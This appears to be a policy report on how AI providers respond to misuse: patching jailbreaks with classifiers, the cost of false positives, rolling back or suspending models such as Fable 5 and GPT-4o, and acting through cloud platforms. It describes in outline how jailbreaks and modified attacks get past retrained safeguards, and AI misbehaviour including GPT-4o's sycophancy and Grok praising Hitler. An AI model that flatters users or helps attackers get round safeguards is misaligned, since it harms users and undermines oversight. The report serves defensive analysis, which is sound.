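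Training the classifier may have taken only a few of those 18 days or most of them. During that period Anthropic also reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, compared Fable 5 with other models, and had government researchers test the old and new safeguards. Because the model was offline, Anthropic was under commercial pressure to finish but was not racing attackers who were using it.

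Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the new classifier flagged. Flagging them is a mistake by the company's own standard, because it lists debugging as a task its cybersecurity classifiers should allow. If Anthropic is right that the reported technique unlocked only routine defensive work, the update made Fable 5 less useful to programmers while adding little security, though it probably helped settle the dispute with the government.

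Anthropic later removed many of these interruptions. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure overstates how much better the classifier became at telling attackers from programmers.

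A provider can block a whole subject quickly, but it may need weeks to safely restore access for legitimate users, such as patients asking about their lab results. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then rewrote the classifier's written rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. This took "several weeks", and the update arrived on August 7, almost two months after launch. It reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

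In its fastest published fix, OpenAI repaired two security flaws within one business day. The flaws were in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and were found by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. Combined with an attack on the model, the flaws could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and CAISI reported it immediately.

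The one-day figure covers the time from CAISI's report to the repair. It excludes the time CAISI spent finding the attack, which was considerable because its experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. The repair concerned product security, and OpenAI does not describe it as a classifier update. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements, but the one-day figure comes from OpenAI.

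OpenAI's work with UK AISI is a closer match to the process of updating a classifier. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. The teams met about once a week, which suggests steady improvement, but each fix did not necessarily take a week.

xAI's edits to Grok's prompt in 2025 corrected the company's own mistakes, not misuse by customers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14. For a few hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. Those hours measure how long the public saw the problem. They do not show when staff noticed it or how long the correction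 took.

Prompt edits are also dangerous because they are fast. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever changed Grok's prompt had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised stricter checks, public copies of its prompts and a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers.

Grok failed again within two months. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's timeline. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, a software update brought back old instructions, and Grok began to praise Hitler. Staff noticed the next morning and tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

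The 16 hours therefore ended when the chatbot was shut down, rather than when its prompt was edited. Staff noticed the problem in the morning and the chatbot went offline at about 3 pm, which implies a delay of at least three hours. Deleting a line from a prompt takes seconds, but staff first have to know which line to delete. A provider can shorten the exposure by restoring the last prompt that worked and investigating afterwards.

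Outsiders cannot easily check this account. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) attributes the behaviour to an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI added over the weekend and removed on Tuesday, July 8. xAI later blamed other lines in the prompt, but the technology writer John Gruber (2025) found that at least one did not appear in the company's published prompt history. He suggested that xAI publish every new prompt automatically.

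A week later, xAI edited the prompt of its newer model, Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) identified a new line instructing the model to rely on independent analysis. A public prompt history like xAI's lets outsiders see what a company changed and when, if the history is complete.

Jailbreak fixes rarely leave such a record. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. The two researchers want an independent organisation to publish how long each company takes to fix reported jailbreaks, which would make their speeds comparable for the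 first time.

They also dispute Google's position that such fixes require long-term effort, citing methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports their view for attacks similar to those examples. Google's position is stronger when attackers keep adapting, as its own researchers' results show.

### What a small rise in false positives costs

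Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and ten attackers are using a new jailbreak to send 200 harmful requests each. The provider releases a classifier that blocks 99% of these harmful requests but also raises the share of harmless requests that the service blocks from 0.05% to 0.10%.

The new classifier stops 1,980 harmful requests a day. It also blocks about 50,000 more harmless ones, or 25 for every harmful request it stops. As with mistaken bans, this happens because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, here by about 50,000 to one.

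Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Stopping each attacker for a day means 5,000 mistaken blocks. Few providers would accept that to stop someone writing spam, but many would to stop someone designing a pathogen. The effect on legitimate users also depends on what happens to a blocked request. Most users lose a little quality if a weaker model answers it, but a request that fails may break a customer's software.

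The provider can improve the ratio by applying the new classifier to fewer accounts. Suppose new accounts send 5% of the traffic but include nine of the ten attackers. If the provider checks only those accounts, it still stops about 1,780 harmful requests a day, and extra mistaken blocks fall to 2,500. The remaining attacker keeps access, so limiting the classifier this way would be a poor choice if one person could cause a catastrophe.

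Long sessions make false positives more noticeable. A coding agent may send 500 requests while it works on one task. If each harmless request has an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 22% of such sessions will be blocked at least once. At 0.10%, about 39% will. In practice, false positives tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so most programmers would have fewer interruptions than these estimates, and those who work on security would have many more.

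A classifier can also keep blocking harmless requests after it has stopped being useful. If the ten attackers find another technique after two days, the classifier will stop almost no misuse from then on but will still block 50,000 harmless requests a day, or 1.5 million in a month. An emergency rule should therefore have an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

### A patch closes one known route

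A classifier trained on a reported jailbreak protects best against that jailbreak. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, modified attacks were about 16 times as likely to get past the retrained defence as attacks similar to the reported one, assuming both had worked equally well before. If the original and modified versions each succeeded in 30% of attempts before the update, an attacker would afterwards need about 830 attempts on average with the original, but only about 50 with the modified version.

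An automated program can easily make fifty attempts, but each one gives the provider a chance to notice. At the end of UK AISI's tests with OpenAI, UK AISI's experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but they set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests. An ordinary customer who triggered as many warnings would probably have been banned before finishing a jailbreak.

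Alfano and colleagues also found that their probe would have missed some attacks. They replayed successful attacks on Beam and checked which ones the probe would have caught. The share of attempts that succeeded without a warning fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours they tested, down from 77. The attackers had never faced the probe, and a determined group that could adapt to it probably would have done better.

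Attackers may have many new ways around an update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Fast updates are still useful because attackers need time to find a new route after the provider closes one. Suppose they need 30 hours, as long as the testers took to find the one serious weakness in Anthropic's production system. If the provider takes three days to close each route, the attackers have a working one about 71% of the time. If it takes six hours, they have one about 17% of the time. Several groups searching at once and sharing their results would have a working route more often.

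Some jailbreaks exploit an ability that the model needs for its ordinary work, and Anthropic expects these to take a long time to fix. A narrow classifier may not be able to distinguish the attack from ordinary work. If it can't, the provider has to block the whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology, or stop offering the model until it finds a better solution.

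## Rolling back or switching off a model

If a provider can't block a dangerous use of a model narrowly enough, it can roll back to an earlier version or switch the model off. Both measures affect every customer, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Switching the model off is technically simpler because the provider only has to stop answering requests. A rollback keeps the service running, but the provider needs the older version ready and enough computers to run it.

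### How a provider replaces a model in service

Every API request names the model the customer wants. The gateway looks up the name and passes the request to a computer that has the matching version loaded. Some names always point to one fixed version and often include its date. Others are aliases, which point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. In a chat app, the provider usually chooses the version itself, and users see only a product name.

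To roll back, the provider points the alias at the older version. That edit takes seconds, but the older version can handle the traffic only if enough computers have it loaded. Large models fill the memory of expensive processors, so few providers would keep a second full set of computers idle. Instead, the provider switches its computers to the older version in batches. It stops sending new requests to a batch, lets the computers finish their current answers, loads the older version, tests it and starts sending requests again.

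If a provider rolls back a model in batches, and each batch contains a share f of the computers and takes h hours to convert, the whole switch takes h / f hours. With batches of 5% that take an hour each, the switch takes 20 hours, and the service runs 5% below its normal capacity throughout. Batches of 25% would finish in four hours, but the service would lose a quarter of its capacity, and many requests could fail at a busy time of day. A provider can prepare by leaving the previous version on a tenth of its computers for the first few weeks after a launch, so that it can immediately move the most suspicious accounts to those computers if something goes wrong.

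Some customers request a model version by its fixed name because they have tested their software with it, so changing an alias does not move them to another version. An attacker can also request the dangerous version by its fixed name, so the provider has to disable that name too. Requests that use it then fail unless someone redirects them to another model, which the customer may never have tested.

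After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig published a client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advising companies to check their model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to the suspended models. The firm considered the order especially important for companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model, because they could start using a restricted model without deciding to.

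### When an older version is safer

A rollback helps against misuse only if the new version caused the problem. The new version may have a dangerous ability the old one lacked, or its training may have accidentally weakened a safeguard. Staff can check by running the reported technique many times on both versions. If the technique produces harmful answers in 60% of attempts on the new version and 2% on the old one, a rollback removes nearly all of the danger. If the old version produces them in 50% of attempts, a rollback removes only a sixth of the danger and still disrupts every customer.

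Many attackers do not need the newest model. Most of the misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved older models, so withdrawing the latest version would hardly have affected it.

A rollback can make misuse easier. The older version may lack protections added since, and probes fitted to the new model may not work on it. The provider may also lose evidence. If Anthropic moved customers from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, this would remove access to the more dangerous abilities. But Anthropic would store nothing from customers with a zero data retention agreement, so its investigators could not review what those customers did after the move.

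### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

The rollback with the best published timings was a response to a faulty model update, not to misuse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

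According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored users' reactions over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

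OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update in stages. In an April 29 post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. During a misuse incident, it might be better to start with paying users, since someone running a large operation is more likely to be paying. Better still, the provider could start with the accounts it already suspects.

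The update was in service for about five days, from Thursday to Tuesday, and the rollback took only one of them. The prompt edit was a useful stopgap because it began to reduce the flattery before the slower rollback started, but such an edit would work less well against a jailbreak.

OpenAI might also take longer to notice a version that helped attackers, because they would have every reason to keep quiet about it, whereas millions of people could see the flattery and complain. But OpenAI tested more carefully for misuse than for flattery before a launch. Its safety tests, which could block a release, focused mostly on malicious users, and it had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

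OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially judged that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Training could weaken a safeguard against misuse in the same way, and a rollback would then be a good remedy because the previous version would still have the safeguard.

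### How Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

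On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use either model, and threatening criminal and civil penalties.

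The order covered foreigners inside the United States because export rules can treat giving them access to a controlled technology as an export. It therefore applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Status notices show how the shutdown spread. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice from 8:50 pm Eastern time. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. That notice is apparently from 9:26 pm, though IsDown does not state the time zone. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) records when Notion, which makes office software, disabled Fable 5 in its product. Pingoru's *Netlify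 incident* (2026) records when Netlify, a web hosting company, acknowledged that requests for the model were failing.

| Eastern time | What happened | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm, June 12 | Anthropic received the order | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posted its suspension notice | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posted its notice | 4 h 5 min |
| About 10 pm | Users had lost access to Fable 5 | About 4 h 40 min |
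| 11:04 pm | Notion announced that it had disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |
| 4:25 am, June 13 | Netlify reported failing requests | 11 h 4 min |

The rollout therefore took at most about 4 hours and 40 minutes on Anthropic's side. Some of the network breaches the company has described took only two to three hours. But Anthropic may have spent much of the rollout time reading the order, talking to officials and coordinating with cloud platforms.

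The technical step is probably much faster. On July 17, a mistaken billing requirement stopped users from selecting Fable 5. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5648* shows that Anthropic applied a fix 12 minutes after announcing the problem and closed the incident 55 minutes later, though some users had to restart their apps. This suggests that Anthropic can change who may use a model within minutes, although correcting a billing setting is not the same as shutting down a model.

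The shutdown may have strained the remaining models. IsDown's log of Anthropic's service shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the natural replacement for Fable 5, 73 minutes after the suspension notice, and at least four more episodes over the next four days. Anthropic's models had also produced errors earlier that week, and the log does not give a cause, so customers suddenly switching from Fable 5 is only one possible explanation.

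### The dispute over the order

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak did not justify a shutdown. In a statement that evening, it said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which is a strong argument against the shutdown as a way to stop that particular behaviour. One of those models, Opus 4.8, remained available throughout, as did Kimi K2.7, an open model that Anthropic could not have switched off.

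Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report and reached a similar conclusion. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that defenders ordinarily ask, which the model was meant to answer. Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, so her opinion is not fully independent. However, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

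The administration was more concerned about what else the jailbreak might unlock. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, argued that if the safeguards on Fable 5 failed, people would gain access to the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had described as dangerous. An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, Haiku 4.5's ability to reproduce one result does not settle the matter, because a better jailbreak of Haiku would not unlock anything more dangerous.

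There was some evidence that a better jailbreak was possible. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic had published this result when it launched the model. But neither the administration nor Amazon has publicly shown that Amazon's technique could achieve anything comparable.

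The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking claims that Anthropic initially said it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. CNAS gives a more neutral account, in which the order followed when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. These versions could all be partly true if Anthropic was willing to work on a fix but not to take the model down in the meantime.

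Whether Anthropic could meet a deadline also depended on what officials wanted fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that Anthropic could probably block one technique within days, but that no company could promise to prevent every future jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. If those reports are accurate, Anthropic could not have met the demand by any deadline.

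Other conflicts made agreement harder. According to Axios, the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had removed that customer's access without needing such a threat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* quotes Anthropic as saying the White House did not mention this concern in its talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

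The order may not have been lawful either. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly those available only through an API. Anthropic complied anyway. A company that receives such an order on a Friday evening cannot realistically wait for a court to decide whether it is valid.

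### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but later that week the two sides were reportedly working on a deal. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic built a new classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards.

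Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards. The government's first concern was evidently who could use the models. Approving a short list of known American organisations was easier than approving a service open to the public, so a provider that keeps such a list can restore at least part of its service early.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed to the government’s conditions for the return: to look for and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

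According to Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*, the suspension lasted 19 days and was Anthropic's longest incident in a year. Anthropic withdrew the models in less than five hours, but restoring them took roughly a hundred times as long, for almost entirely non-technical reasons. Anthropic had to develop a fix, test it with the government and negotiate the terms on which it could offer the models again.

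### What the shutdown cost

The effect on customers depended on how they had built their software. Notion switched its users' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so those agents could keep working, although perhaps less well. Netlify customers' requests failed if they specified Fable 5 by name. Notion closed its incident on the evening of July 1, within a day of the announcement that the model would return.

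A company may not be able to switch to a replacement model right away. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether their own policies, promises to customers, data-handling rules or industry regulations required a review of the new model. A hospital or bank may need to test a model before using it, and can't finish that on the evening of a shutdown. Another law firm, Steptoe, concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model. This is good advice, but a company that follows it has to pay to test and maintain its software with at least two models.

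All of Anthropic's partners also lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. They had been using it to find software flaws and repair them before criminals found them, and many were responsible for software that other companies depend on. But criminals could still use other models. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration that week he had used a less capable Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine. Moussouris called the shutdown an "own goal" for national security, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

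The effect of switching off a model depends on who has access to it and what the alternatives are. If only one model can find a certain kind of flaw, switching it off stops both attackers and defenders from using it to find those flaws. The attackers may lose more, because defenders have other ways to protect themselves, such as restricting access to a vulnerable system. But if attackers have an equally good alternative, the shutdown mostly hurts people who obey the rules.

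The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. In October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus warned investors that government actions could lead to lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. Those customers had a particular reason to switch because the order had been aimed at them.

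### Why a provider hesitates to switch a model off

Suppose a provider thinks there is a probability q that a newly reported jailbreak is dangerous. If it is, a shutdown prevents harm worth H per hour. The shutdown costs the provider and its innocent customers C per hour. It is worthwhile on average if:

q × H > C

If q is 5% and C is $2 million an hour, the shutdown has to prevent at least $40 million of harm an hour if the jailbreak is dangerous. An attack on a power grid or a bank could cause that much damage, but a typical data theft probably would not. H includes only the harm that the shutdown would prevent, so it is close to zero if attackers can do the same thing with Kimi K2.7.

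The provider loses revenue as soon as it switches the model off, while the victims of an attack bear most of H. A provider that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to wait too long. It also has an incentive to believe that a jailbreak is minor. A government has the opposite incentive, because officials do not lose the revenue but may be blamed for an attack. In June, both sides acted roughly as one would expect from these incentives, although that does not prove that either was wrong about the jailbreak.

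Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. This objection is reasonable, since testers will keep finding narrow jailbreaks in every leading model. It is weaker against a short pause while staff examine a specific report, because a pause need not commit the company to recalling a model every time.

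A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or paused access. That may be hindsight, and a company should not have to accept every such demand. But a voluntary pause has a large practical advantage for the provider, because the provider can decide when to end it. After the order, Anthropic needed permission to restore its product.

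A provider can also restrict a model without shutting it down completely. CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the risk. Its options, from mildest to most severe, are patching a single jailbreak, strengthening safeguards, limiting access to verified users, and cutting off the public. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 over the weekend, as it was already blocking almost all biology questions. Programmers would have had many more interruptions, and this might not have satisfied officials who wanted the model offline. But most customers could have kept using Fable 5 for writing, research and analysis while the two sides examined Amazon's report.

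A partial restriction has to be ready in advance. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that officials waited about 75 minutes before Amodei took their call on June 12. With a 90-minute deadline, a provider that still has to reach its chief executive, agree on a restriction and test it will probably run out of time. If the provider had already tested the restriction and authorised the staff on duty to apply it, it could use the full 90 minutes to negotiate.

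## Acting through cloud platforms, other companies and authorities

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it could cut off customers on its own API but had to ask AWS to do the same on Bedrock. Providers often depend on others in this way. They may also need a rival to cancel a stolen key, a victim to lock out an intruder, or the police to find someone planning an attack.

### Who holds the controls on a cloud platform

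On Azure, OpenAI has almost no part in handling misuse of its models. Microsoft runs them on its own computers, without any connection to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, and does not give OpenAI customers' prompts or the models' answers. OpenAI therefore cannot see an attack there or ban the attacker. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review of their data. Automated checks may still run on their traffic, and if these find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow the customer's traffic, suspend the customer or ask it to accept human review again.

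Google's rules for storing prompts depend on the model, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For most of its own models, Google may store prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers flag them as suspicious. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms are exempt by default. For other companies' models that Google designates "Advanced AI", including every version of Fable and of OpenAI's Astra and Sol, it logs all prompts and answers and keeps them for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer search these logs with automated tools, but Google, not the developer, contacts the customer and can suspend its access.

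Google scrutinizes one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), less closely. Its logs stay in the customer's environment, and Google's staff do not review them if the customer has a master agreement. Google can still search for suspicious patterns automatically, but its staff may have to ask the customer what a pattern means.

| Service | Who reviews flagged content | What the developer sees | Who can close the account |
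|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Nothing | Microsoft |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS | None of the stored traffic | AWS |
| Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google, with monitoring by Anthropic | Traffic that customers must agree to share | Google |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Flagged content | Microsoft controls logins and keys |

Some customers don't want the developer to see more of their data. InfoQ (2026) reports that content flagged on Foundry can leave Azure for review by Anthropic's staff. It quotes a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models on Foundry because of concerns like this about data handling. If the bank chooses a service that hides its data from the developer, the developer loses a chance to notice a thief using the bank's key.

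### How a provider's order reaches the platform

Withdrawing a whole model is relatively simple because the provider only has to name it. AWS posted its notice about Fable 5 apparently 36 minutes after Anthropic's.

Banning one customer is harder if the provider can't see the platform's traffic. Anthropic may recognise an operation on its own API and suspect that the same people also use Bedrock, but it doesn't know which Bedrock account is theirs. Anthropic could describe a pattern to AWS, such as the fixed batch of headlines, stories and image prompts that the Bangladeshi operator requested. AWS could then search its stored traffic for that pattern.

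Such a search only works if AWS has kept the traffic. AWS lists only two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, whose traffic it stores to detect abuse, and it exempts some eligible businesses until December 31, 2026. For the older models involved in most of the disclosed misuse, AWS might have to watch for the pattern in new requests instead.

The platform then makes its own decision. All three platforms may contact the customer before suspending them, but Google and Microsoft can act without waiting in severe cases. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account and may suspend customers who do not reply. This is reasonable for a careless business, but a thief who has taken over the account may reply in the customer's place.

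The platforms' abuse-monitoring documents set no deadline for acting on a developer's request. If Anthropic takes a day to confirm its suspicion and the platform takes another day to check it, the attackers can continue for two days. The companies could avoid much of this delay by agreeing in advance that a named person at the developer can request a temporary suspension, which the platform applies immediately and reviews afterwards.

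### Companies that host open models

When another company hosts an open model, the developer can report a suspicious user but usually cannot order a ban. Only the host can close the account or revoke the key. AWS, for example, can suspend a Bedrock customer for misusing gpt-oss.

A ban by one host achieves less when many others offer the same model. If ten companies host it and each needs a day to notice a scammer, the scammer can get ten days of access by moving from one to the next, changing only the address their software calls. If the first host warns the other nine and they can recognise the scammer, access ends after about a day.

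Hosts of open models rarely publish accounts of the misuse they stop, so little evidence exists of how quickly they act. The best-documented case of a host acting on its own authority involves a closed model, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which Microsoft was running on Azure.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. It found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group responsible, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had built software that let people use the stolen keys without writing their own code. Its members resold access, and the buyers made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

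Before going to court, Microsoft revoked the group's access "upon discovery" and strengthened its safeguards, according to Masada in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. He gives no date or time for the revocation.

The lawsuit came much later. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* dates the complaint to December 19, and Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that a judge had authorised the seizure of a website by the time the filings became public.

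| Date | Step | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovers the misuse | 0 |
| December 19, 2024 | Microsoft sues ten unidentified people | Almost 5 months |
| January 10, 2025 | The court filings and the website seizure become public | About 5½ months |
| February 27, 2025 | Microsoft names four defendants | About 7 months |

Microsoft spent almost five months investigating and preparing its case, and the court authorised the seizure within 22 days of the complaint. Even 22 days is far longer than the moments it takes to revoke a key, so a lawsuit is of little use for stopping an attack in progress.

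The lawsuit let Microsoft take over a website important to the operation and gather evidence about who was behind it, neither of which revoking keys could do. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members of the group speculated about who would be named and blamed one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Others published the lawyers' names and personal information. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of deterrence. It shows that the lawsuit alarmed the group, but Microsoft does not report whether key theft declined.

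The four named defendants appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, where a judgment from a Virginia court may be hard to enforce. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Seven months after discovering the misuse, Microsoft was still preparing to refer the case to prosecutors and police.

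### Sharing signals between companies

Microsoft could cancel only the keys it had issued. Its complaint alleges that members of Storm-2139 also sold access to other companies' AI services, in one case with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. If Microsoft shared the network address of the group's server, another company could search its records for requests from that address and cancel the keys used to make them.

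Companies already exchange such leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners and investment experts, translate messages to victims and forge passports and legal notices. OpenAI banned their accounts and passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. The report gives no dates for the lead, the bans or the signals, so outsiders can't tell how much time the cooperation saved.

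Companies can usually share a web address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file without disclosing anyone's conversations, but attackers can change both quickly. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. Some of the group's malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates. A warning about a group's methods, such as the kind of login page it imitates, is likely to stay useful longer than a list of its files.

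Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a customer a criminal and four others ban the customer without checking, an innocent business could lose access to every leading model in one afternoon. Companies that receive a signal should therefore investigate before acting on it, unless it identifies something that is unsafe no matter who uses it, such as a publicly leaked key.

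In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) suggests that officials decide on the second day whether to warn other AI companies and the maintainers of affected software. Details that could help others repeat the attack would go only to those who need them to investigate or repair the damage. That restriction makes sense, but the timetable would be far too slow when a customer is already breaking into a network. Xiyue presents it as an early proposal for cases where a model may have produced a new kind of attack.

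### Warning the victims

Once an attacker is inside a network, warning the victim can help it more than banning the attacker's account. The provider may know from its logs which systems the attacker entered and what data the attacker copied. GTG-20006, for example, used AI to register its own devices in victims' accounts. A victim that only changes its passwords might leave those devices connected, so a useful warning would tell it to look for them.

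Warning a victim by email may not be safe. The same group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. If Anthropic emailed such a company, the attackers might read the warning first and hurry to copy the remaining files. Calling a number from an independent source would be safer, although the person who answers may suspect a scam.

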